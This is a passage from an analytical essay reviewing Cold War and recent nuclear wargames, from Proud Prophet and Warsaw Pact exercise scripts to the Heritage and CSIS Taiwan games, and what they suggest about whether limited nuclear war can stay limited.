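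War Room's article gives two versions of what Red did, and the order of events matters. In the step-by-step account, Red answers nuclear shells in kind, both sides escalate, and the general response comes from Weinberger, who is following NATO's doctrine. In its discussion of lessons, the article says that Blue had assumed the Soviets would stop and accept a ceasefire after limited strikes, and cites Karber's observation that they responded with massive retaliation. Karber may have meant a later stage of the game. If Red answered a few shells with a massive strike, Blue's limit failed at the first attempt. If both sides escalated in steps, each understood the other's last move well enough to match it, but they had no place to stop. The step-by-step account is closer to Schelling's doubts about rungs above first use than to a simple failure of recognition.

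War Room describes a single course of play in Proud Prophet, from the attack on Bonn to the general nuclear response, although retellings sometimes claim that every scenario ended in all-out war. It mentions the earlier test simulation but not its result. Unless the blanked-out pages contain other runs, Proud Prophet is a single game and cannot show how often such games escalate. War Room adds that wargames in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes, but it doesn't identify them or say who played Red.

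The article also says the after-action report remarked that signals one side thinks simple and clear are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". The remark is difficult to trace in the released text. It would summarise the perception view well, but without the missing account of play a reader cannot tell which signals it referred to, or whether Red had misunderstood them or just disliked them.

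The evidence is better for the game's effect on the people who ran Blue. By Bracken's account, Weinberger and Vessey decided that many of the strategic concepts they had inherited were irresponsible or did not fit American capabilities. They dropped early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack. Bracken has said elsewhere that Weinberger's main lesson was how badly prepared the United States was for a crisis whose dynamics it did not understand. That is a sensible lesson to draw from a single game, and it holds even if Red did not behave as the Soviets would have.

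### Limited use in Warsaw Pact exercises

Warsaw Pact staffs played the same war from the other side, and some of their papers have survived. The HQ of the Combined Armed Forces' *Task for the Operational Command Staff Exercise Soyuz-75 for the 4th Army* (1975) is an army staff's briefing for an exercise held that March. In the scenario, the "Westerners" attack at 6 a.m. on 17 March. The attack fails and they retreat 15 to 70 kilometres into West Germany, so NATO's command decides to use nuclear weapons. From 6 a.m. on 19 March it begins limited use, then moves to the "mass use of all nuclear means", and the "Easterners" launch mass strikes in return.

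The briefing describes the limited stage in part of one sentence, with no targets, number of weapons or duration. The limited use is supposed to come before NATO's mass strike on the 4th Army, but both begin at six that morning. The mass strike lasts until nine, and an appendix lists 42 Western strikes on the army's units in those three hours, with yields from 10 to 60 kilotons.

The players start at this point and must report their losses, restore the army's ability to fight, deal with the consequences of the strikes and plan further operations, with a draft order due by one in the afternoon. Their missile troops have already taken part in the front's first nuclear strike, so no player has to decide how to answer a limited attack.

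Soyuz-75 is weak evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a Western strike that stayed small, because in the script NATO abandons the limit. It is better evidence of how the planners understood a limited strike. They wrote the limited strike as the opening of a large one, too brief to need a decision.

The rule in SH'CHIT-76, an exercise held the following year, left even less room for a limit. The Pact's forces were to use their nuclear weapons as soon as it became clear that the West was about to launch "any form of a nuclear strike". On the fourth day after the war began, they discovered that NATO was about to strike. At eight the next morning they fired 172 tactical weapons, with a total yield of 4.6 megatons, across the full depth of NATO's territory, and NATO struck afterwards. Five years later, in ZAPAD-81, the Pact's first strike came one minute before NATO's.

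Under such a rule, Red fires in response to Blue's preparations. Blue could limit its strike to a single shell on a remote target and send a carefully worded message, but Red would learn of this only after it had fired. Beforehand, Red would have seen only the communications traffic. Blackwell reports that during NATO exercises the Warsaw Pact intercepted commanders' requests for nuclear weapons, followed the authorisations and identified the units that would deliver them. In principle, Moscow could also have learned from such intercepts that NATO was releasing only a few weapons, but the rule in SH'CHIT-76 did not distinguish between a small release and a large one.

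Both sides feared being too slow, which made waiting harder. The Soviets believed that American forces could hit key targets with tactical nuclear weapons within minutes, while the Americans concluded from their own exercises that NATO could not strike before the Soviets did. A commander who believes the enemy is faster has a reason to fire before he knows how large the enemy's strike will be.

### How each side studied the other's exercises

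Blackwell counts over 200 land-based nuclear exercises by the two superpowers between 1950 and 1990, and concludes that the messages each side meant to send through them rarely got through. Exercises are easier to interpret than a nuclear shot because the other side has months to study them. If even these messages rarely got through, one sent in the first hour of a nuclear war would be unlikely to.

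Blackwell's finding that the Pact crossed the nuclear threshold when NATO did rests on nine exercises reported for 1961 to 1970. It is unclear whether "NATO" here means the alliance in its own exercises or the West as scripted in the Pact's. The scripted West is more likely, because his source is a 1971 memorandum on Soviet concepts of war in Europe, and he cites the same pages of it for how quickly war went nuclear in Soviet and Pact exercises. If so, the timing would be expected to match, since the scripts always had the Pact detect a coming Western strike and fire just before it. The match would show that the planners applied their rule consistently, but it would not be independent evidence that the two alliances had the same threshold.

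The evidence that Pact planners borrowed from NATO is more direct. Soviet exercise planners wrote that they had examined REFORGER, the American exercises that rehearsed the return of troops to Germany, for figures and formulas to use in their own. The designers of KRAJ-73, a Pact exercise, based it explicitly on an analysis of several NATO exercises held in 1973. In its script, NATO uses tactical nuclear weapons along the front when it starts losing the initiative, then provokes a global nuclear war, with 107 strikes on Poland. Years earlier, Pact analysts had used the exercises they watched to estimate when NATO would first use nuclear weapons. They calculated in 1962 that it would do so within 46 hours, and in 1963 that it would do so within ten.

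REFORGER-75 is an example of what they were watching. It was a two-sided free-play exercise south of the Fulda Gap in central Germany, with a division on each side. Orange, the side representing the Warsaw Pact, used 13 nuclear weapons on the third day to break through Blue's positions, and soon followed with a hasty nuclear strike on Blue's divisional command post. Blue counter-attacked, Orange fired again, and the controllers paused play to disentangle the troops. The exercise ended on the ninth day with both sides firing tactical nuclear weapons. The Americans playing the Pact fired first, whereas in the Pact's own scripts the West was always about to fire first. Both alliances practised against an enemy that would not hold back, and each could observe the other's exercises.

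(The exercise director's report on REFORGER-75 is also discouraging about Blue's end of the signal. He found that the staffs did not understand the procedures for selective release, the kind of release that a limited strike needs, and that they had not solved the problem of warning their own subordinate units before a strike.)

The Soviets did not understand NATO's change of strategy as NATO intended. After watching the exercises FALLEX-68 and WINTEX-71, they concluded that MC 14/3 had lowered the threshold at which NATO would use nuclear weapons. This was reasonable, because a government that has smaller nuclear options may well use one sooner, and MC 14/3 was meant to make the Soviets think NATO would. But a limited NATO strike intended to show restraint would then have confirmed what Soviet planners feared about NATO.

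The two sides also disagreed about what particular weapons were for. The US Army had atomic demolition munitions, nuclear mines for blocking an advance. Many American planners came to think they would use them sparingly if at all, because emplacement and release took so long, but Pact planners expected thousands of them. In a 1973 Pact exercise, five mines halted two Soviet armies, and in a 1974 exercise a single line of advance contained 1,145 chambers for them. By the early 1980s the Soviets were worried that NATO would use the mines as a step in escalation, although exploding one on NATO's own territory looks like about the most defensive nuclear shot Blue could choose.

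Some of the misreading was deliberate. After NATO's exercise SIDE STEP in 1959, which dealt with logistics and refugees following a Soviet first strike, a senior Soviet general reported that NATO had been the first to use nuclear weapons. Western historians who have examined the archives think that he knew better and exaggerated to keep the Soviet Union's allies in line. Many East German intelligence analysts concluded, correctly, that American plans were defensive, and kept this from their Soviet superiors because it contradicted the official line. So it might not have been enough for one competent officer in the East to recognise a limited strike for what it was. He would have had to tell people who did not want to hear it, within hours. (NATO's release exercise Able Archer 83 raises the same worry about misreading, and comes up again in the section "How umpires, scripts and stopping rules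 decide the outcome".)

### The objection that Americans played Red

The obvious weakness of Proud Prophet, and of SIGMA before it, is that no Soviet or Vietnamese official took part. When Proud Prophet's Red team refused to stop after Blue's limited strikes, the game showed what American analysts believed about Moscow. War Room concludes that the American participants misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game alone can show at most that Blue's players disagreed with the Americans playing Red. Outside evidence is needed to determine which team was right.

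The Pact documents provide that outside evidence, and they mostly support the way the American Red team played. Soviet, Polish and East German staffs, writing for their own officers, had the Pact either answer nuclear use with mass strikes or strike first. A CIA report dated 30 June 1983, the month of the game, drew on accounts of Polish exercises and found that the stated doctrine on nuclear strikes had not changed since the 1960s. In the typical scenario, the Pact detected NATO's preparations and launched nearly simultaneous strikes. If anything, the Red team in Proud Prophet was more restrained than the Pact's own scripts. It waited for Blue to fire nuclear shells and then answered with weapons of the same kind, whereas the staff in SH'CHIT-76 would have sent 172 warheads before the first shell landed.

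This reply has two weaknesses. One of the stated aims of SH'CHIT-76 was to get better at changing over to nuclear operations, so its script had to include them. And if Pact planners wrote early nuclear use into their exercises because they had seen it in NATO's, and Americans then took those exercises as evidence of Soviet intentions, some of the agreement between the American Red team and the Pact documents comes from NATO's own exercises.

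American intelligence analysts argued for years over whether the exercises showed what Moscow would do. Those at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, concluded from what they observed in exercises and Soviet academies that the Pact would fight the way it trained. CIA analysts considered how a campaign would probably develop and doubted that the Soviets would strike first, whatever their academies taught. John Hines, who worked on the Soviet military from the 1970s to the 1990s, later interviewed many of its former leaders. He accepts that pre-emption was operational doctrine from the late 1960s into the early 1980s, but rejects the inference that exercises reflected what would have happened. He still thinks, as he did then, that the Soviets were unlikely to start a nuclear exchange at any level, and he thinks too many analysts of the period overstated Soviet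 readiness to pre-empt. He also says he grew less certain of his conclusions as he learned more.

A Soviet command-post exercise in 1972 supports his caution. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took part, and it was to end with the launch of three real missiles carrying dummy warheads. A Soviet general who described it to Hines recalled that when the time came to press the button, Brezhnev was pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was really only an exercise. In the scripts, leaders would order a mass strike within hours, perhaps because of an intercepted message. Brezhnev might have done so in a war, but he might equally have asked for more time, which would at least have given him a chance to see how few weapons NATO had fired.

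## The view that limits can hold after first use

Brezhnev's hand shook at a dummy launch, and a real nuclear exchange would presumably have frightened him more. People who think a nuclear war can stay limited base their case on that fear. After a few shells have exploded near a bridge, both countries still have their cities, their governments and most of their people. Each has nearly as much to lose as before, and the danger of losing it has grown. If fear of general war kept leaders from firing the first shell, it would be odd for that fear to vanish when general war has become more likely.

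In *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, Costlow (2023) makes this argument against critics who call limited nuclear war impossible. He also thinks they misuse the idea of a survival instinct, because people in danger may flee as well as fight. For a government, fleeing would mean a political accommodation.

Fear can also push a leader to fire first, as in the Warsaw Pact's scripts. A defender of limits can answer that firing first makes sense only if it would destroy the enemy's missiles before launch. A first strike on an opponent with missiles on trucks and submarines would probably leave enough weapons to destroy the attacker's cities, so a frightened leader who understood this would have more reason to stop.

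### Costlow's reasons for restraint

Costlow wrote his study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, because he thought commentary on the war in Ukraine listed the pressures towards nuclear use and left out the reasons for caution. He gives seventeen reasons why a leader might hold back. Seven apply when a nuclear state is fighting a non-nuclear one, six when two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war, and four when states have already begun limited nuclear strikes. The table groups the reasons by how they work.

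| Source of restraint | Before first use | After first use | What it needs from the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | They may join the war, turn away from the attacker or build nuclear weapons of their own | | Nothing |
| Politics and reputation | Nuclear use may look weak, immoral or out of proportion to the war's aims, and may cost public support | | Nothing |
| Military doubts | The leader's own forces have performed badly; enemy defences may stop the strike; an equal reply would hurt his side more | The balance of forces beyond a limited exchange looks unfavourable | Strength, but no cooperation |
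| Something left to protect | Escalation may run out of control; a good settlement may become impossible | Further strikes would endanger limited gains; the leader wants only to win or save a battle | Willingness to stop |
| Reading the other side | The opponent's nuclear alerts show more resolve than expected | A cornered opponent may become desperate, so the attacker spares what it values most | Clear signals, or an understanding of what the attacker has spared |

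Thirteen of the seventeen reasons concern the decision to fire the first weapon, including all those that do not depend on the opponent. Costlow does not treat the lists as exclusive, and a leader who has fired once may still worry about losing an ally. But the first use has already done some of the damage to the leader's reputation, and allies have already had to decide how to respond.

Of the four reasons that apply after first use, only an unfavourable balance of forces works without the opponent's cooperation, and it restrains only the weaker side. The wish to win or save a battle is the hardest of the four to reconcile with limits holding. A small strike that rescues one army from defeat may leave the other facing defeat, which gives its government the same motive to fire.

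Costlow sets three conditions for a nuclear war to stay limited. Both sides must believe that it can, both must prefer it to general war, and at least one must be able to demonstrate this credibly to the other. Sceptics who stress misperception mostly doubt that anyone could meet the last condition. Costlow assumes for the sake of argument that command and control works well enough for a leader to send a signal of restraint, and leaves aside whether the enemy would read it correctly. He says repeatedly that he is not making a prediction. He also notes that three American defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Harold Brown and Caspar Weinberger, disagreed about how likely limits were to hold but agreed that the United States had to try. (Weinberger's own attempt, in Proud Prophet, ended with the general nuclear response.)

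His list shows that leaders would have reasons to stop. To find out whether those reasons would outweigh the pressure to continue, researchers need games in which both sides can choose what to do after the first shot.

### Azure Dragon

In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, ran Azure Dragon, an exercise about a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay and Peters (2026) report in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that fifteen people with policy, political and defence backgrounds formed an American and a Chinese team. Each team acted as a committee advising its national leader, and a control team gave both teams guidance and a situation report at the start of each of the four turns.

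Play began three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. About 20,000 Chinese troops held a beachhead around Taichung, and in some categories the United States had less than 40 per cent of the munitions and fuel it needed. China had already dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In the opening turn, China raised its force on the island to 60,000. The United States moved aircraft with nuclear bombs to South Korea and Japan but kept its strikes conventional. China then adopted a policy of answering any nuclear strike in kind, threatened Guam, and warned American allies that hosting nuclear-capable forces made them targets.

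In the third turn, Chinese troops broke out of the beachhead. The Americans wrecked the Chinese navy but could not save the island. In the fourth turn, with precision weapons and jet fuel nearly exhausted, the American team sent B-21 bombers carrying a mix of nuclear and conventional weapons to attack Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, and positions in the South China Sea.

The game ended there, before China could reply. Keay and Peters nevertheless conclude that nuclear escalation could be contained below a large-scale strategic exchange. They note that both teams preferred military targets and avoided cities, and that three-quarters of respondents to the post-game surveys agreed that selective targeting could keep nuclear use within the theatre. But the Chinese players said afterwards that some nuclear retaliation was guaranteed, and that they would have considered nuclear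 airbursts over air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters themselves write that a large-scale nuclear exchange would have followed if the game had continued.

It is hard to see how one game can support both statements. The survey answers don't help much, because neither team had yet been hit by a nuclear strike and had to decide how to respond.

The teams seem to have chosen their own limits, since Keay and Peters mention no rule against larger strikes. During the third turn, the American players discussed how to respect China's red lines and concluded that they should not attack the mainland or use nuclear weapons on the beachhead. One turn later they bombed the mainland. They still did not use nuclear weapons on the beachhead, although some of them decided afterwards that an early nuclear strike there would have worked better, and the Chinese players said it was the move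 they had feared most.

Keay and Peters leave open whether escalation would have stayed limited if nuclear use had been more extensive or lasted longer. They planned to explore the exercise's open questions by having a language model replay the scenario many times.

### One model on both sides

*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the course of each war and controlled both countries. The researchers gave the model a theoretical framework and data from Azure Dragon. They ran four versions of the scenario 100 times each, varying factors such as alliance cohesion, leaders' appetite for risk and the conventional balance from run to run.

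In the baseline version, which stayed close to the exercise, China won 32 per cent of the wars and the United States 21 per cent. Another 24 per cent ended in negotiation, 21 per cent in stalemate and only 2 per cent in catastrophic escalation. But most of the wars never went nuclear. The United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5 per cent of runs and China in about 15 per cent, so a limit could fail in only about twenty wars. If both catastrophes were among those twenty, the failure rate was about one in ten.

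In a second version, the United States struck the beachhead with nuclear weapons at or near the start, and a general strategic exchange followed in 13.7 per cent of runs. Because 13.7 per cent of 100 runs is not a whole number, the count probably left some out. In another version, which began with a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam, 37 per cent of the wars ended in negotiation and 22 per cent in stalemate. Keay and Peters conclude that theatre nuclear use need not lead to all-out war and can settle into what they call "optimal instability", in which both sides have strong incentives to escalate and strong reasons to keep the war limited.

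These wars continued past the first shot, which is an advantage over Azure Dragon. But the simulations were meant to test a framework that included optimal instability, and the researchers had built that framework into the model's instructions, so it would have been more surprising if the model had produced wars that did not fit.

Having one model play both sides is a more serious problem. When GPT-5.1 determines China's response to an American strike, it has already determined why the Americans fired and how far they mean to go. In a real war, Beijing would urgently need to find that out. The design therefore comes close to assuming that Costlow's condition is met and a side can demonstrate its restraint. Misunderstandings occur only if the model writes them in. The section "What repeated games and language-model players add" covers simulations in which each side has its own model.

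Keay and Peters use the results to argue for a larger and more varied American theatre nuclear force. They want stealth aircraft with nuclear bombs and cruise missiles, perhaps based in or rotated through Guam, Japan, Australia or South Korea, along with nuclear-capable intermediate-range and hypersonic missiles. They also want Washington to plan for possible first use against an invasion fleet, its ports or troops on Taiwan's beaches, and to consider choosing targets or delegating authority in advance. Heritage says its papers do not necessarily reflect its own views, but elsewhere it has argued for more nuclear weapons and more types of them.

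The simulations support the request for more weapons better than the interest in firing first. When Keay and Peters gave the United States a larger theatre force, its share of victories rose from 21 to 35 per cent and China's fell from 32 to 19. When they had the United States strike first, it won about a quarter of the wars, an improvement over the baseline so small that chance alone could easily produce it in 100 runs. The rise in general exchanges from 2 to 13.7 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance.

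### The CSIS games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run games in which players had to deal with the consequences of first use. In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham report that three of the team's 15 games ended in a "nuclear holocaust". Pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule.

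Cancian (2024) and the other two organisers give the full account in *Confronting Armageddon*. The 85 participants played American, Chinese and Japanese theatre commanders in 2028. Each turn covered three and a half days, and probability tables determined the results of conventional fighting. At the end of every turn, a team could offer a ceasefire on one of four standard sets of terms, which it could amend. Play was to continue until the teams reached a settlement or a general nuclear exchange took place.

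In five games, no one detonated a nuclear weapon. In two more, China detonated one high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse disrupts electronics without causing blast damage on the ground, but no one used nuclear weapons directly against forces or cities. Both of those games ended with China withdrawing. In the other eight, at least one side used nuclear weapons for their destructive effects. The table does not include the electromagnetic pulse detonations.

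| Game | First nuclear strike | What followed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | China: one weapon on the leadership bunker in Taipei | China threatened Japan; the US struck the city of Ningbo | General exchange |
| 4 | China: Taiwanese troops | Each side struck the other's nuclear forces; the US then made ten attacks on cities | General exchange |
| 5 | China: three large weapons on Taiwanese troops | The US fired ten small weapons at the Chinese beachhead | Ceasefire; pre-war position restored |
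| 6 | US: over 1,000 warheads on China's nuclear forces and related targets | China struck US nuclear forces, Taiwanese troops and Honolulu | Ceasefire; China kept an enclave |
| 9 | China: five large weapons on Taiwanese troops, and a demonstration off Hawaii | No US nuclear reply; Japan pressed for a settlement | Ceasefire; China kept an enclave |
| 10 | China: about 50 weapons at US warships | The US struck early-warning sites conventionally; China issued an ultimatum, then attacked cities | General exchange |
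| 11 | China: air bases in Japan and targets on Taiwan | The US struck China's nuclear forces; China struck Alaska and Hawaii | Ceasefire; China kept an enclave |
| 13 | China: 19 small weapons on Taiwanese troops | No US nuclear reply | Ceasefire; China kept an enclave |

Five of these eight games ended in a ceasefire and three in a general exchange. The ceasefires are weaker evidence that limits can hold than they first appear, because a war can stop being limited before it ends in a ceasefire. In game 6 the American strike would probably have killed at least 10 million people in China at once, and the exchange that followed caused several million American civilian casualties. The fighting in game 11 also reached both countries' territory. The teams stopped short of destroying everything they could, but their wars were no longer limited in any ordinary sense.

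Games 9 and 13 stayed much smaller because the American teams never used nuclear weapons. Of the eight games, game 5 is the only clear case in which both sides struck the battlefield with nuclear weapons and then stopped. The Chinese team almost fired again in that game, but settled after the Americans promised not to recognise Taiwanese independence.

Game 6 is also a good test of the argument from fear. The American team thought China could not retaliate without committing national suicide, since the United States still had hundreds of weapons in reserve. China retaliated anyway. After the strike on Honolulu, the American team could have destroyed China's cities but accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan instead. Fear of the next step seems to have stopped the American team, but only after it had failed to stop the Chinese team and millions had died.

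### Limits the players chose

Within the games, the teams were free to go as high as they liked, and some went all the way. The limits that held were mostly ones the players chose. No Chinese team began with an attack on American cities or nuclear forces. Most regarded a nuclear strike on Japan as equivalent to one on the United States, and only one carried it out. None attacked Guam. (In one of two exercises that CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, reported, Red did hit Guam with a low-yield weapon after Blue attacked the Chinese mainland.)

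Sparing cities seemed to be the most important limit. Cancian reports that attacks on cities always brought attacks on cities in return. In two of the general exchanges, American teams aimed at military facilities inside Chinese cities and considered these military strikes. The Chinese players saw the civilian casualties and treated the strikes as attacks on the population. A limit against attacking cities is simple in Schelling's sense, but here the two sides disagreed about what counted as attacking a city.

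The games did not follow the rule about cities as consistently as Cancian suggests. The United States did not answer the strike on Honolulu with one on a Chinese city. Matthew Cancian (2025) later wrote in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that China destroyed several American cities in games 6 and 11 before getting its settlements. Game 10 is also hard to fit to the rule. The report's summary attributes all three general exchanges to American attacks on cities, but in its description of game 10, China attacked cities first, after a conventional American reply and an unanswered 24-hour ultimatum. If that description is right, the targets changed from warships to cities with no American nuclear strike in between.

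That sequence is also evidence against one of the more hopeful results of the Heritage simulations. In the version with the strike on Guam, Keay and Peters found that the United States could sometimes win by continuing the conventional war without using its own nuclear weapons. CSIS teams tried this after destructive nuclear strikes in games 2, 9 and 10. Two of those games ended in a general exchange, and in the third the American team gave in under pressure from Japan. A conventional reply worked in game 12, but China had used only an electromagnetic pulse.

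### What the rules contributed

Players asked their national leaders, played by the control team, for permission to use nuclear weapons. The control team approved every request, without telling the players that it would, so that the organisers could see as many cases of escalation as possible. The organisers warn that the results therefore don't show how likely nuclear use is, and they think real political leaders would restrain it more often.

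The rule also made it easier to stop fighting after first use, though this effect is less obvious. The control team approved ceasefires as readily as strikes, so no president or party leader rejected the terms his commanders had negotiated. Taiwan had no team and could not refuse a deal that left a Chinese army on its territory. The organisers included ceasefire offers because without them every game could have led to total nuclear war. That was reasonable, since real governments can negotiate too, but the five ceasefires partly reflect how easy the game made it to agree on one.

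The games continued for longer after first use than Azure Dragon did, which gave their limits more chance to fail. But once the teams had agreed on a ceasefire, they did not have to keep it. They also did not conduct the later negotiations or find out whether China would use its enclave to take the rest of the island.

Cancian and his co-authors acknowledge that the spirals of attacks on cities may be an artefact of the games, because players do not suffer the consequences of nuclear war. A leader who saw a real city burn might look for a way out. This is the argument from fear again, and a wargame is poorly suited to testing it.

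The organisers' assumptions about conventional fighting also strongly influenced which side fired first. In the CSIS games, the combat tables tended to give China early success and then a supply crisis between the third and fifth weeks, and China fired first in seven of the eight games in the table. In the eighth, an American team that wrongly believed it was losing fired first. In Azure Dragon, the Americans started short of munitions and fired first. Cancian reports that no CSIS team turned to nuclear weapons to replace exhausted conventional ones, but the American team in Azure Dragon did roughly that. In both projects, the side that used destructive nuclear strikes thought it was losing, and the starting stocks and combat model heavily influenced which side that was.

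The two groups give opposite advice about weapons. Cancian and his co-authors recommend no additions beyond the current American modernisation programme, because US teams never lacked a suitable weapon and an American lead of about 1,550 warheads to 840 did not deter China. Matthew Cancian adds that more theatre weapons would make American first use more tempting, although first use never helped the United States in the games. In the Heritage simulations, extra American weapons did make Chinese nuclear use somewhat rarer, but a single model determined both what the Americans threatened and whether China believed it.

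The CSIS games also suggest that a limit might hold because one side concedes. In games 9, 11 and 13, China used nuclear weapons first when its invasion was failing, the United States eventually gave way, and China kept a foothold on Taiwan. The United States might have to accept that outcome to keep such a war limited, but if China expected it to do so, China would have more reason to use nuclear weapons.

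## The view that players hold back before the threshold

The organisers of the CSIS games thought real political leaders would restrain nuclear use more often than their control team did. The crisis games that American officials played during the Cold War give that guess some support, because the players could have started a nuclear war and mostly chose not to. People who stress this conclude that experienced officials don't escalate quickly when the choice is theirs. They think fast escalation is so common in scenarios because the writers put it there.

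Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, criticises the scenarios for assuming that a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons. He argues that scenario writers skip the argument about that decision because they want to work out what to do after it. Dozens of wars and crises since 1945 have involved nuclear states, and in none of them did a leader decide to use the weapons. One of Michaels's examples is the scenario that Khalid Kidwai, a general who used to head the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning, used to justify short-range nuclear weapons. In it, India invades with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels objects that Pakistan has a large army to deal with such a force, and that India would hardly want to occupy a hostile country of 240 million people.

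Organisers still write the first use of nuclear weapons into the scenario. In the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), the scenario has Russia move into a Baltic state, start to lose, and then use nuclear weapons, so the game cannot show how likely first use is.

### The Berlin games of 1961

On 22 August 1961, nine days after East Germany began to wall off West Berlin, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, proposed a weekend game about the crisis. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze 1961) lists possible players from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, including McGeorge Bundy, Carl Kaysen, Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. Schelling, who had helped devise the format, was to be one of two people from RAND among the observers and administrators.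 Nitze was worried about leaks, so he gave the event a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

Red and Blue were to have four members each. At every session, each team would write a strategy covering its immediate moves, the replies it expected and its response to each. The control team would then carry both strategies forward to a later date, add events in other countries, and give each side its own intelligence about the new situation. Four sessions would fill two days. After that, the teams would read each other's papers and everyone would judge how the crisis was likely to end. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), an archive record, dates one game to 8–11 September and another, at Camp David, to 29 September–1 October.

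Schelling was probably the organiser who told WGBH that such games rarely came close to nuclear use. He thought the war in the first game he took part in would go nuclear too fast for events in Europe to matter much, so the game was supposed to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. After many games, nothing much had ever happened there.

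His description of the play helps to explain why. The scenarios usually began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops moved in, cutting off about 7,000 Americans and nearly as many British and French troops in Berlin. Blue might send a column down the autobahn with orders to keep moving, clear obstacles and shoot only if shot at. Each team tried to make the other take the next dangerous step. Both thought that once Soviet and American soldiers fired on each other under orders, the two countries were at war, so Red preferred to use East German troops. The players were therefore mostly holding back at a threshold far below nuclear use. The games are good evidence that officials avoided a shooting war between the superpowers, but few can have tested what the same officials would do once they were losing one.

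In another game, American, British, French and German players tried a new procedure that divided a crisis into three stages, with decisions agreed in advance for each. WGBH's speaker recalled that after two and a half days everyone agreed the procedure had changed only the form of the argument, from what to do next to which stage they were in. A government that commits in advance to escalate at a certain point may still find reasons to think it has not reached that point.

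The control team fed the players false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. The organiser attributed this to the caution of senior American officials, who could not bring themselves to act recklessly even in a game, and to their belief that Soviet leaders were similarly cautious. That belief weakens the evidence, because Americans played Red, as they did in Proud Prophet, and the Warsaw Pact's exercise scripts show much less caution.

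Nitze had asked the teams to devise the best strategies they could for each side's objectives, not to predict or imitate what either government would do. If the players followed that instruction, their restraint shows that they thought escalation was a bad strategy, but not that they would have avoided it under pressure. Nitze also warned that a single "experiment" could not prove much, and asked the players not to take the course of events too seriously.

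### Pauly's twenty-six games

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly drew on the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. Senior civilian and military leaders took part, facing both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents, and note-takers often recorded the discussions afterwards in which the players explained their choices. Other scholars had found that the American public had few scruples about nuclear weapons. In a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly presented the games as a way to find out whether the people who would advise a president were different.

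He concluded that players declined to launch nuclear attacks mainly because they feared nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations and thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that players referred to retaliation in twelve games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three (Ludvik gives two elsewhere in the review) and precedent in one. Several reasons could appear in the same game.

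These are counts of reasons, not nuclear strikes. Michaels, summarising Pauly, writes that nuclear escalation did not feature in "many of these games", so it may have featured in others.

The most persuasive evidence for the view may be a game called DETEX. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as they could, but the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. If players refused to use nuclear weapons only because scenarios made it look suicidal, they should have been willing to use them in this game.

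Ludvik admires the work but thinks its findings are less secure than they look. Pauly's online appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. The first, POLEX I, is described as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, no one would expect the players to use nuclear weapons. A game is evidence for the view only if nuclear use was a serious option in it, and readers cannot tell how many of the 26 games meet that condition.

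He also finds about a quarter of the coding debatable. In EPSILON 72, for example, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action they faced, and nobody would assure them that using the weapons would not cause escalation. Pauly coded this as fear of retaliation alone, although the players' first point was about practicality. Only two of the reasons appeared alone in any game, retaliation in five games and practicality in one (SIGMA I). So the records do not show whether concern for reputation would stop a player who was not also afraid of retaliation or doubtful that the weapons would work.

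Ludvik does accept the finding on ethics. He argues that if officials had a strong moral taboo against nuclear weapons, they would have mentioned it more often. This inference may be hasty, because people seldom state objections that everyone in the room shares. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, describes players who made moral choices without putting them in moral terms. It also reports that mathematicians at RAND were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games while social scientists held back. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who plays such a game becomes cautious.

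Pauly and two colleagues have since defended this kind of evidence in general terms, arguing in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that archived games let researchers study events too rare or too secret to observe directly (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider 2022). There is no better source than these games on how officials of the 1960s talked about using nuclear weapons, but the argument doesn't settle how to code what they said.

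### Two answers to one Baltic crisis

Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020) describes two American discussions of the same scenario, both held during Obama's presidency. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* summarises them. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic country, NATO forces counter-attack and start to win, and Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or at a base in Germany.

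Lower-level officials of the National Security Council played the game first. The military officers among them wanted to respond to the opponent's use of a nuclear weapon with one of their own. A civilian proposed that NATO, which was already winning, should keep fighting conventionally and rally the world against the first country to use a nuclear weapon since 1945. After hours of discussion, a majority agreed with him.

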